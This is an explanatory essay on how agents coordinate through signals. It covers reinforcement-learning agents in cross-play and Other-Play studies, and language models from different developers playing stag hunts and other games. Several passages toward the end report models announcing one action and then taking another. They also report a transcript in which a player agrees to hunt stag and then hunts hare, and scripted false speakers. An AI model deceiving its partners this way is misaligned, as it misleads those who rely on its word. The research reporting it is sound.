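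The players can't get stuck with uninformative marks, because random draws keep disturbing the proportions. As soon as \* is slightly more common in the north than in the south, Roberto succeeds slightly more often by answering it with north, and each success strengthens the link between \* and north. The uninformative mixtures are therefore unstable, and the process ends in one of the two perfect codes. Since the urns start even, both codes are equally likely.

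The result depends on the two places being equally likely. If Susan were in the north nine days out of ten, Roberto could meet her 90 per cent of the time by always going north, so a code would help much less.

### How larger codes get stuck

With three places and three marks, the players can settle on a code that is only partly useful. Suppose Susan sends \* from both the north and the south, and either # or & from the east. When Roberto sees \*, he goes north or south at random, and when he sees # or &, he goes east. They always meet when Susan is in the east and half the time when she is in the north or south, so they meet on two days out of three.

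Neither player can improve this alone. If Susan starts sending & from the south, Roberto goes east and misses her. If Roberto starts answering & with south, he misses her too, because she sends & only from the east. They would have to make both changes together. With two places and two marks, a sender who uses \* for both places leaves # free to acquire a meaning, but here the spare mark has become a second word for east.

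The urns keep the balls for other pairings, so the players could in principle still escape. But each success with the current pairings makes those balls a smaller share of the total, and a new pairing may never work often enough to catch up. *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020), which used the same kind of learning, found that resetting the accumulated rewards often helped agents escape such traps.

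A learning rule can give extra weight to past success. For example, if a player squared the number of balls before working out her chances, a 3 to 1 split would count as 9 to 1. *Stability and evolution of synonyms and homonyms in signaling game* (2022) reports that this sort of learning settles down faster in a group of agents but doesn't always lead to a full code. An early accident can become a habit before the players have tried the alternatives.

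### Trying every rule a partner might follow

Computer scientists have asked whether a player could learn to work with any partner. Leshno and Sudan build on work by Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, who found that a machine can complete a task with almost any suitable partner, even without a common protocol, if the goal is well defined and the machine can detect its own progress. For example, a computer attached to an unknown printer could try one set of commands after another, provided it could tell when a page had come out.

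Leshno and Sudan recast the problem as a repeated game in which two players choose between two options, see each other's choices, and want to match. Susan lists every rule that Roberto might be following. She assumes he is following the first and plays whatever would coordinate with it. For each rule, she can work out how many misses to expect before they start matching, and if she sees more than that, she goes on to the next rule. If Roberto is following rule 500, she will never get past it. She might stop earlier, at a rule that isn't his, but only if their choices have started to match anyway.

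The method works if Susan can list the possible rules and Roberto never becomes impossible to work with. The list can include every rule that a computer could follow. But suppose Roberto gives her one chance to enter a ten-digit binary password, and chooses at random forever if she gets it wrong. No single strategy works both for this Roberto and for one with a different password.

Even a forgiving partner's rule can take a very long time to find. There are about a thousand possible rules written in 10 binary digits and about a million written in 20, and each extra digit doubles the number. Trying rules from shortest to longest may therefore take exponentially longer as the partner's rule gets longer. A cleverer search doesn't always help. Suppose Roberto lets Susan try again after every wrong password but changes the password each time. With 10 digits, she needs an average of 1,024 attempts,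 or about 10,000 rounds, and with 20 digits, about 21 million rounds.

Learning an ordinary code is much easier than guessing a password because Roberto can learn the code one mark at a time, whereas a wrong password doesn't show Susan which digits were right. Ten marks can stand for ten places in more than 3.6 million ways, but if Roberto sees where Susan goes each day, he will know her code after about 19 days on average.

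It also matters that only Susan is searching. If Roberto used Susan's fixed rule with the names of the two options swapped, he would pick one option whenever she picked the other. Each would then see the mirror image of what the other saw, so they would keep making opposite choices forever. Leshno and Sudan conclude that no computer could run a fixed rule that coordinates with every partner a computer could imitate, because one of those partners would be the rule's own mirror image.

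Coin tosses solve this problem too. In Leshno and Sudan's method, each player repeatedly decides at random whether to learn or to keep still. With probability 1/2 she learns by trying the next rule on her list. Otherwise she keeps still by sticking to one of the two options, each chosen with probability 1/4, until there have been too many misses. If both players do this, they are certain to coordinate eventually. They don't have to agree on who will learn from whom, because independent coin tosses will sooner or later give them different roles.

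### Codes in the laboratory

People can build codes from marks that mean nothing to them at the start, though they don't always succeed. In an experiment published in 1998, Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle gave senders private information and a set of meaningless messages. Sender and receiver had the same interests in some games and conflicting preferences in others, according to *Information Transmission and Preference Similarity* (Blume, 1996). Senders sometimes came to reveal what they knew and sometimes didn't, but behaviour tended to settle into an equilibrium either way. Because players changed partners, the experiment shows how a small group develops a code, and a fixed pair might do it faster or slower.

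*Evolution of communication with partial common interest*, a later paper by the same four researchers, examines games in which the players' interests overlap only in part. It compares meaningless messages with messages that had a meaning from the start. People managed to communicate under all four sets of incentives, but not reliably. Familiar meanings often wore away or changed, and some receivers kept believing messages that misled them. A ready-made code may therefore not last if the speaker gains by misusing it.

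Selten and Warglien (2007) asked pairs to invent names for geometric figures, using a few letters that cost money to send. When new figures kept appearing, pairs had more reason to build names out of parts, with one letter for the shape and another for what was inside it. Roberto gains the same advantage when separate symbols stand for the cuisine and the district.

All these players knew which events were messages, but Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009) tested players who did not. Two players each moved a figure around a grid of four coloured squares, and they scored if both finished on the same colour. Each could see the other's movements but not the other's colours. There was no separate channel for messages, so a player had to use her movements both to reach a square and to tell her partner something, and her partner had to notice that she was signalling.

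Successful pairs often began by settling on a favourite colour. When that colour was missing from a player's grid, she might make a strange movement, such as going back and forth. Her partner could then guess that the movement was deliberate and that the usual plan was off. The pair needed a usual plan before a departure from it could mean anything. Much simpler learners may also be able to work out what counts as a signal. The blogger Stephen Downes describes a model in which agents that learn only from rewards discover which feature of their surroundings is the signal, as long as the other features are unrelated to it.

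### The price of early failures

Each of these methods works only if the players meet repeatedly, get some feedback about whether they succeeded, and can tolerate early failures. If Susan and Roberto had only one dinner to arrange, none of these methods would do better than guessing. If they never found out whether a dinner had succeeded, they would have no reason to keep one code rather than another. They can tolerate a few missed dinners to get a code they will use for years, but Paul Revere could not have risked losing battles to learn what the lanterns meant.

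Players lose more from a failure in the stag hunt, and they also learn less from it. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0 instead of the 7 she could have had by hunting hares with her partner. Hunting stag together earns each player only 2 a day more than hunting hares together, so it takes three and a half successful days to make up for one failure. And if Artemis sends a new signal, goes after the stag and finds herself alone, she can't tell whether Calliope misunderstood the signal or understood it but didn't believe it.

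## Do trained agents understand signals invented by other agents?

People bring similar habits even to meaningless marks. Software agents can start without such habits, so they provide a stricter test of what strangers can do without a shared language. Researchers train these agents by reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Susan and Roberto's urns were a very simple version of this. Most agents are now neural networks, which have many adjustable numbers in place of the balls.

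Two agents usually train together, which researchers call self-play. To test whether separately trained agents understand each other, researchers use cross-play, in which they pair a speaker from one training run with a listener from another and give them no further training. Almost all of these games reward both agents equally, so neither can gain by misleading the other. The games therefore test whether the listener understands the signal, but not whether it can trust the speaker.

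### How a free signal gets a meaning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game in which the speaker sees either a cat or a dog. She can turn a light bulb on or leave it off, and neither choice directly affects the score. The listener sees only the bulb and guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points if the guess is right and loses 10 if it is wrong.

Suppose the speaker turns the light on with probability ½ + x when she sees a dog and ½ − x when she sees a cat. The listener guesses "dog" with probability ½ + y when the light is on and ½ − y when it is off. If the two animals are equally likely, the chance of a correct guess is

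(½ + x)(½ + y) + (½ − x)(½ − y) = ½ + 2xy.

An untrained pair has x and y close to zero and guesses correctly about half the time. If y is slightly positive, raising x improves the result, and a higher x then makes raising y helpful too. If both start slightly negative, the same process pushes them the other way, so small chance differences at the start determine which code the pair learns.

| | x and y at the start | Correct at the start | Code after training | Correct after training |
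|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.01 and 0.02 | 50.04% | On means dog | 100% |
| Run 2 | −0.01 and −0.02 | 50.04% | On means cat | 100% |

If we pair the speaker from run 1 with the listener from run 2, x is ½ and y is −½, so the guess is always wrong. Two agents that ignored the light would guess correctly half the time.

Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play and got both codes. In cross-play, about half the pairings scored +10 and the rest −10. (The same game has since been tried on language models, by Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*.)

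An agent may not understand messages from a copy of itself. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), messages raised the success rate of two agents trained together by about 29 percentage points, but by only about 4 when each agent played with its own copy. Each agent had learned to send messages in one code and read its partner's messages in another.

### Training against relabelled partners

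One remedy is to make arbitrary codes useless during training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give each agent in every training game its own relabelling, chosen at random from a list of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. An agent earns a high reward only if its strategy works with partners that have swapped the equivalent options.

In the simplest example, two players choose from ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine better levers, but a separately trained partner has only a 1 in 9 chance of having settled on the same one, so such pairs average 0.11. Other-Play shuffles the partner's nine equal levers during training, so agents can't learn to rely on any one of them. The 0.9 lever stays in place because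 no other lever has the same value. Agents trained this way all choose it and score 0.9, even with partners they haven't trained with.

We can see what the method does to a free message by applying it to the light bulb. Half the time, relabelling swaps "on" and "off" for one of the agents, which turns y into −y. The average chance of a correct guess is then

½(½ + 2xy) + ½(½ − 2xy) = ½,

whatever x and y are. The light can't help, so training gives the agents no reason to use it.

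In the full game, the speaker can also end the game at once for a reward of 1, or remove a barrier so that the listener can see the animal, which reduces the reward by 5. The listener can decline to guess, which is worth 0.5. Removing the barrier gives the pair 10 − 5 = 5 with any sensible partner. If q is the chance that two strangers use the same code, relying on the light gives 20q − 10 on average, which is better than 5 only when q is above 3/4. For agents from unrelated runs, q is about one half, so the speaker should remove the barrier.

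Off-Belief Learning, the method in the 2021 paper, reaches this solution without a list of relabellings. Each agent acts as if all earlier moves were random but all later ones will be sensible. A light switched at random carries no information about the animal, so the listener declines to guess. The speaker therefore scores more by removing the barrier, and agents from separate training runs all scored 5 when paired with each other. They can coordinate without a shared code because the listener sees the animal directly, but this means they no longer use costless talk.

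### Hints that are true by rule

Researchers often test these methods on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The team tries to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can spend one of a few tokens to point out all of her partner's cards of one colour or one number. Hints are therefore not costless, and the rules require them to be true.

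Agents trained in self-play add private meanings to these hints. In the 2020 experiments, one agent hinted one colour to get its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. The rules treat all five colours alike, so Other-Play relabels them. The table shows average scores from the two papers, which used somewhat different networks.

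| Training method | With own partner | In cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with a prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

The prediction task made agents judge whether each of their own cards was ready to play or safe to discard. On its own, it helped slightly more than relabelling, probably because it encouraged agents to rely on the literal information in hints. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning at level 1 rely almost entirely on that information. Agents at each higher level interpret earlier moves as if an agent from the level below had made them, which brings back some conventions in a predictable way.

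The rules of Hanabi serve as a common language because they give a hint such as "These cards are green" the same meaning for every agent. Agents can build further meanings on that hint if they all reason from it in the same way. The rules of the light bulb puzzle don't give the bulb's signals any shared meaning to start from.

Other-Play also needs someone to supply the relabellings. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025), each agent found its own by searching for relabellings that turn one successful strategy into another. These agents scored 21.64 in Hanabi cross-play, compared with 4.02 for self-play agents and 8.61 for Other-Play agents given the colour relabellings. This study used a different basic training algorithm, so Other-Play's low score suggests that its success depends heavily on which algorithm is used.

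The results were weaker in Overcooked V2, a cooking game. Learned relabellings raised cross-play scores from 6.74 to 15.8, but the agents' scores with their own partners fell from 162 to 28. The method also fails when two players choose between two levers twice, because it doesn't determine whether they should repeat their first choice or switch. Goyal and Janssen found the same ambiguity with two restaurants.

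### What the designers have already agreed

All these methods assume that the people who build the agents have agreed on how to train them. Hu and colleagues describe the problem this way in their 2020 paper, where designers who can't discuss a particular game in advance must choose a training rule for all games. Agreeing on a training rule is much less demanding than agreeing on a code, since one agreement can cover games that nobody has thought of yet, but the designers still need a language to reach that agreement.

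The agreement seems to hold despite small differences in how people implement it. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in technical details and kept the 11 that played well enough with their own partners. In the cooperative game Yokai, separately trained agents averaged 4.89 points with agents of the same version and 4.85 with agents of other versions. The test covered only one game and one method.

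Differences in rewards can matter much more. For the 2021 paper, Hu and colleagues trained one Hanabi agent to favour colour hints by giving it a small bonus for them early in training. Other-Play agents, which tended to communicate through numbers, scored 21.77 with each other but only 4.05 with the colour-hinting agent.

### Making some messages cheaper

Other-Play avoids arbitrary codes, but agents can sometimes find a code that isn't arbitrary. Paul Revere and the sexton could find one if lighting a second lantern took extra effort and one route was more likely than the other. Bullard and colleagues gave agents the same two kinds of clue. Messages used different amounts of energy, and the kth most common meaning occurred with a frequency proportional to 1/k.

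With five meanings, the frequencies are about 44, 22, 15, 11 and 9 per cent. Suppose five messages carry penalties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. There are 120 codes that give each meaning its own message, and the best one gives more common meanings messages with smaller penalties. Its average penalty is 2.19, while the reverse order averages 3.81. However, swapping the messages for the two rarest meanings raises the average only to 2.21. A training run can easily stop at a nearly perfect code like this, and another run may stop at a different one.

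In the first results, trained agents understood their own partners much better than they understood agents from other pairs. Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, trained five pairs of agents to communicate five meanings with ten possible messages. Every pair was about 97 per cent accurate. When agents were matched with partners from other pairs, accuracy was 15 per cent if messages were free and 58 per cent if they had different costs, with large differences between pairs. A listener that ignored the messages and always guessed the most common meaning would have been right 44 per cent of the time.

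They also had simulated robot arms communicate through movement. A separate observer learned from some of the arms and then tried to understand others it had never seen.

| Number of meanings | Always guessing the most common | Observer sees the movement | Observer receives only the energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 75% | 97% |
| 5 | 44% | 37% | 76% |
| 10 | 34% | 30% | 61% |

The observer understood the arms better when it saw less information, because the full movement contained many details that differed arbitrarily from arm to arm. The arms had encoded their meanings in their energy use, but the observer rarely discovered this unaided. Training the arms to save energy before they learned to communicate raised the observer's score with ten meanings from 30 to 56 per cent, even when it saw the full movement.

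Messages with equal costs cause a further difficulty. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) studied this with 17 messages. One had the lowest cost, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. Agents trained by self-play picked one message from each group arbitrarily, so their accuracy fell from 95 per cent with their own partners to 24 per cent with unfamiliar ones. Other-Play relabels the messages within each group, which teaches the listener to treat all four alike. Accuracy was then 93 per cent with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. A method that discovered the groups by comparing trained agents did equally well.

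That method's cross-play results show that agents need both clues.

| | Meanings equally common | Some meanings more common |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages free** | 20% | 27% |
| **Messages differ in cost** | 20% | 93% |

Agents can't match the most common meaning to the message that takes the least effort to send if all meanings are equally common, as Susan's destinations are, or if no message takes any effort to send.

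The cost only gives both agents the same way to rank the messages. It is not meant to prove sincerity, as Artemis's sacrifice before the stag hunt is. Even so, these experiments do not show strangers giving meaning to free signals.

### More partners, and pictures

Training with many partners does not necessarily prevent private codes. Hu and colleagues (2020) trained a population of agents together on Hanabi, but this did not produce good cross-play. A population can settle on a code as arbitrarily as a pair can, just as Susan's town and Roberto's town could each adopt a different restaurant. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also say, in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, that training with more varied partners often fails to make agents reliable with new ones.

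Larger groups help a lot, however, when the messages are pictures. In Kim's *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), the speaker saw an image and sketched it with 20 straight strokes, and the listener had to pick the matching image out of ten. The two usually saw different examples of the same thing, such as two handwritten sevens. Kim trained 16 separate groups of each size and tested speakers from one group with listeners from another.

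| Images | Group size | Accuracy with strangers | Accuracy within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 22.9% | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 89.8% | 95% |
| Small photographs | 1 | 15.7% | 60% |
| Small photographs | 64 | 46.0% | 60% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. In a group of one, an agent trains by drawing for itself, so it can rely on strokes that only it understands. In a large group, many listeners have to understand each agent's drawings, and each listener has to understand many drawing styles. Strangers understood each other much less well when only one side varied, with many speakers training with a single listener or many listeners with a single speaker.

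Total training rose roughly in proportion to the size of the group, although the number of possible pairs rises with the square of that size. Kim takes this as a sign that agents were not learning a separate code for each partner. Larger groups also drew sketches that looked more like the images, and agents whose sketches resembled the images more closely were easier for strangers to understand.

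Separate groups can arrive at similar signals because the sketches resemble what they depict. With meaningless symbols, a large group would have had no more reason than a pair to favour one code over another. Besides a view of the world, Kim's groups shared the same type of network, drawing tool and collection of images. Even the best sketches looked abstract to people, so agents with a different visual system might not understand them as well.

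Surroundings can also help agents coordinate when they have no separate channel for messages. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) trained agents to focus their visual attention on the same conspicuous objects as their partners. This improved coordination with unfamiliar partners.

### Making a code on the spot

Agents can also learn to build a new code with each partner. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) trained a teacher and a student in a two-stage game. In the first stage, both see the same objects one after another, and the teacher sends a symbol with each. In the second, only the teacher sees one of the objects, and the student has to identify it from the symbol the teacher sends.

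Agents trained by ordinary self-play tend to memorize a fixed code and may ignore the teacher's lesson. Cope and Schoots therefore scrambled the symbols differently in every training game, which made a memorized code useless. The scrambling stayed fixed within each game, so the student could still remember what each symbol had accompanied. This made agents better at communicating with agents they had not trained with. Randomly changing some of the teacher's symbols during a game also helped.

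Cope and Schoots note that full scrambling is a form of Other-Play. In the light bulb game, relabelling made the signal worthless because the speaker could send it only once. Here, a teaching stage gives each symbol a meaning before the agents have to rely on it. The symbols can therefore be costless and completely arbitrary, so this is the closest of these experiments to cheap talk without a shared language.

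The agents still share the sight of the same objects at the same moment, and training has prepared both for a lesson followed by a test. Susan and Roberto could similarly look through photographs of the four restaurants together while she sent one mark for each. He would learn her whole code without missing a dinner. If they only wanted to meet once, though, they wouldn't need the code, because both could go to the first restaurant in the sequence.

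If a community already has a code, a newcomer can study it before joining. The agents in *Learning Translations* (2024) first developed their own code, then learned from recorded examples to translate between it and the community's. This worked well even with little data, including with a human user. Two agents from separate training runs that meet for the first time have no such examples to learn from.

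## Does ordinary language solve the problem for AI agents from different developers?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, don't have to invent a code as the agents in those experiments did. Developers train them to predict the next word in huge collections of human writing. Different developers draw on much the same public web pages and books, so a model from one company has learned nearly the same English as a model from another. If Susan and Roberto were two such models meeting for the first time, "I'm off to Eatery 2" would almost certainly get them to the same restaurant.

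Training on shared text settles most questions about what messages mean before the models meet, but it helps much less with whether to believe them. Human writing contains many bluffs and broken promises, and a model can learn from it what "I will hunt stag" means without learning whether a particular speaker will do so.

### One word between models from four developers

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had models from four developers play a four-player stag hunt: Mixtral from Mistral, Qwen from Alibaba, Llama from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from DeepSeek. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. Hunting hare earns 3 points whatever the others do, and anyone who hunts stag while another player hunts hare gets nothing. In one version, each model first broadcast a single word of its own choice.

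The cooperation rate was zero when the models could not send a word and 96.7 per cent when they could. Some models tried "together" or "hunt", but they soon converged on "stag", although nobody had told them to use it. That word made up 73 per cent of the messages in cooperative rounds. In groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family, the rate was 52.2 per cent without messages and 100 per cent with them.

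This is good evidence that models from different developers understand each other, but not much evidence about trust. A hare hunter gets 3 points however many others hunt the stag, so nobody gains by lying and Aumann's objection doesn't apply. Hunting the stag is also fairly safe. It is the better choice if the chance that all three others hunt it is above 30 per cent, and if they decide independently, each needs to hunt it with a probability of only 67 per cent. Madmoun and Lahlou also told the models that could talk to send a word that would help them coordinate, but gave the silent models no such hint, so part of the improvement may come from the instructions.

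The same study also tested a game in which, each round, players could put tokens into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied and shared equally, and could then pay to punish each other. When each token returned only 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it, players could gain by breaking a promise to contribute. In this version, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but cut average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens, and players who announced that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. When each token returned a full token, giving cost nothing, and messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent. Madmoun and Lahlou repeated this easier version with three OpenAI models and again got full cooperation with messages, but they tested only one developer's models and did not include a stag hunt.

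### Where the same words can still mislead

Agents can still interpret specialised terms differently. Suppose two agents agree to use "slot 1" of a shared schedule. Many programming languages count from 0 and most people count from 1, so the agents may pick different slots while each is sure they have agreed. This can be worse than receiving an unknown mark, because neither agent has a reason to ask what the other meant.

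A model can also infer a meaning that the sender never intended. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) describes a game in which all the players had announced some form of "stag", but OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned that the differences in capitalisation might signal uncertainty and hunted hare.

Promises depend on more unstated conventions than place names do. If you promise a colleague a report and she later says she doesn't need it, most people would consider you free of the promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested how models handle such cases in a scripted workplace chat. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them to. Nearly all of them resumed a promise when a bystander told them to. Two agents that differ in this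 way could both understand a promise and still disagree about whether it was in force.

An agent may also promise something it has no means of doing. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies this problem in agents whose abilities depend on their setup. For instance, an agent without a calendar or timer might offer to send a reminder tomorrow. Checking the agent's incentives wouldn't help the listener, because the agent gains nothing by misleading anyone.

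Models also differ in style. In the conflict games of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), 48.6 per cent of GPT-5's public messages contained open language of dominance or pre-emption, compared with 0.2 per cent of Claude Sonnet's. A threat that is routine from GPT-5 would be a striking warning from Claude Sonnet, so a partner who doesn't know which model is speaking can't tell how seriously to take it. *GPTNT* (2026) had pairs of models defuse a simulated bomb together. On average, models spent more of the game sending messages when their partner was a different kind of model, although nobody had told them who the partner was. They may have had more misunderstandings to clear up, but the amount of messaging alone doesn't show that.

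### Mixed groups of frontier models

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from six developers and found that the models departed from an announced action in 56.6 per cent of cases. But the researchers wrote the announcements themselves and tested one model at a time. Some departures were also sensible. If the lowest effort in a group determines everyone's reward, an agent that has announced an effort of 5 should do less when another has announced 2.

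In a second study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements and put models from different developers in the same group. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but this is the most direct test of newer models across developers. In each of ten rounds, five agents wrote private plans, announced their intentions one after another, and then chose in secret. Shi and colleagues ran each arrangement 20 times.

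Weakest Link is the closest of their six games to the stag hunt, and is a relative of the minimum game that Blume and Ortmann tried with people. Each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5. Its payoff is three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own effort. Everyone gets 5 if all choose 5, but an agent that chooses 5 when somebody else chooses 0 gets −10. If the other four agents will each choose either 5 or 0, choosing 5 is better than choosing 0 only when the chance that all four choose 5 is above 2/3. If they decide independently, each must have about a 90 per cent chance of choosing 5.

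The table gives the average payoff per agent in each round. For the mixed groups, we calculate it from the separate payoffs of the lone agent and the other four.

| Group | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Five Claude agents | 5.0 |
| Five Llama agents | 2.4 |
| Five GPT-5.2 agents | 0.6 |

| Mixed group | Lone agent announces first | Lone agent announces last |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5.2 agent, four Claude | 3.8 | 4.8 |
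| One Llama agent, four Claude | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| One Claude agent, four Llama | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| One GPT-5.2 agent, four Llama | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One Claude agent, four GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| One Llama agent, four GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Groups of only Claude agents reached the best outcome in every round and never broke an announcement. Groups of only GPT-5.2 agents broke 57 per cent of their announcements in the first round and 11 per cent in the last, yet their average payoff rose only from 0.38 to 0.64, and no agent in them ever earned more than 3 in a round. By the end they mostly did what they had announced, but they were presumably announcing little effort, which can keep even an honest group at a poor equilibrium.

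Claude's record was no longer perfect when it played with other models. A lone Claude agent among four GPT-5.2 agents broke 60 per cent of its announcements when it spoke first but only 13 per cent when it spoke last, probably because the first speaker announces a number before hearing the others and then adjusts. If so, the announcement works more like "I will choose 5 if you do too", which is also how many people used their messages in stag hunt experiments. A listener who took it as an unconditional promise would count a change of plan as a lie.

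The results don't depend simply on how many agents come from each developer. Two GPT-5.2 agents in a group with three Claude agents averaged 0.48, while two Claude agents in a group with three GPT-5.2 agents averaged 2.04. With 20 runs of each arrangement, chance may explain some of the difference. Shi and colleagues ran no silent groups, so we can't tell how much the announcements helped.

Shi and colleagues argue that the models read announcements in incompatible ways, with Llama treating them as binding and the other two models treating them as cheap talk. Their main evidence comes from a prisoner's dilemma in which five diners split the bill and ordering the expensive dish is the selfish choice. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62.

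That explanation doesn't fit what Llama agents did among themselves. In groups of five, they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one about 98 per cent of the time, so they neither kept to their own announcements nor followed anyone else's. Because "expensive" reliably meant cheap in those groups, a newcomer who took the announcements literally would have misunderstood nearly all of them. Models that share a vocabulary can therefore still use public announcements very differently, even if Shi and colleagues haven't identified the rule each model follows.

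### What a false message does

A listener can understand a message perfectly and still be wrong to rely on it. In a transcript from *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), one player in a stag hunt replies "Sure, let's all hunt stag this round" and then hunts hare. The player who proposed hunting stag gets nothing from that pairing and hunts hare against the same partner in the next round.

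El Mir and colleagues studied this systematically, using the same four-player game as Madmoun and Lahlou. Their main groups combined the same four models, other groups included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and every group mixed models from different developers. Each group played five rounds, and there were 20 runs of each condition. When all the players were ordinary models, all four hunted stag in 77 per cent of rounds. In other runs, a simple program replaced one or two of the models, always announcing "stag" and then hunting hare.

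The group could not succeed in those runs because catching the stag requires all four hunters. The table shows how often the remaining models responded by hunting stag.

| Round | No false messages | One false speaker | Two false speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 91% | 43% | 23% |
| 3 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| 4 | 86% | 27% | 30% |
| 5 | 85% | 38% | 33% |

In the first round, nearly all the agents believed the message. Most gave up on the stag after one betrayal, which was the right response because hunting hare guaranteed 3 points. In the main groups, Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying for the stag. The models that switched averaged 2.42 points a round, and those that persisted averaged 0.45. One Qwen agent was still hunting stag in the fifth round, after four failures, on the grounds that the repeated cooperative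 words might indicate growing trust.

When the false speaker broke its word only half the time, the others gave up more slowly, and the group succeeded in 12 per cent of rounds. The false speaker averaged 2.64 points and the others 2.37. Occasional lies were therefore harder to respond to than constant ones, as we would expect, because the others still had some chance of success.

El Mir and colleagues also report that cooperation can collapse without any false messages. When they told the models that each could see only its neighbours' words, all four hunted stag together in just 5 per cent of rounds. When they hid the same words without mentioning it, the figure was 100 per cent. They attribute the collapse to the models' uncertainty about what they couldn't see. That may be right, but in the first version they also asked the models whether it was safe to cooperate, and in the second they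 removed the number of players from the instructions and hid some past moves. Any of these changes could have affected the result.

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, but each group contained only copies of one model. In the main setting, a group of five agents succeeded if at least three hunted stag. The experimenters reversed some agents' choices, which changed both what the other agents read and what the reversed agents did. Groups succeeded 97 per cent of the time with one agent reversed and 12 per cent with four reversed. With four reversed, the agents' original choices would still have been enough for success 78 per cent of the time, so most of the drop came directly from the reversed actions. Because the reports matched the agents' actions, the experiment shows how models respond to unreliable partners but doesn't isolate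 the effect of lies.

### What copies of one model can show

Most other experiments pair a model with a copy of itself, which is a poor test of how agents from different developers would coordinate. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that, without exchanging messages, two copies of one model often coordinate better than an equilibrium would predict, especially when they have to choose the same action. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that using models from one family also improves coordination without messages. When two copies talk and then succeed, they may have made the same choice without talking.

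*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 19,200 games of ten rounds each. The players were four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and each model played only against a copy of itself. The four games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to one in which the cooperative action is always best. In half the runs, each agent sent one sentence before every round.

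Across all the games, messages cut the rate at which agents switched actions between rounds from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. In the stag hunt, the share of rounds in which both players hunted stag rose from 56 to 83 per cent. These figures are averages, and the results differed greatly between models.

| Model, in the stag hunt | Switching, silent | Switching, with messages | Stag choices, silent | Stag choices, with messages |
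|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 10% | 48% | 92% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 81% | 15% | 57% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17% | 12% | 91% | 92% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 25% | 25% | 87% | 86% |

Almost all the improvement came from Qwen and Granite. When they couldn't talk, they kept alternating between the two actions, even in the game where one action is always better. Messages mostly broke this habit, which is useful, but Artemis and Calliope face a different problem. Stag was also an easy choice in this version. Each player got 5 if both hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hare, so stag was better whenever the partner was more than 1/3 likely to choose it.

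Lorè and colleagues then replayed recorded games, changing only the latest message, and measured how the model's next choice changed. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, while unrelated sentences about the colour of the sky and the grass reduced it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the unrelated text reduced switching slightly more than the real message did. Some of the effect therefore doesn't depend on understanding the message. But when they presented the unrelated text as the partner's message, all four models switched more often than with no message.

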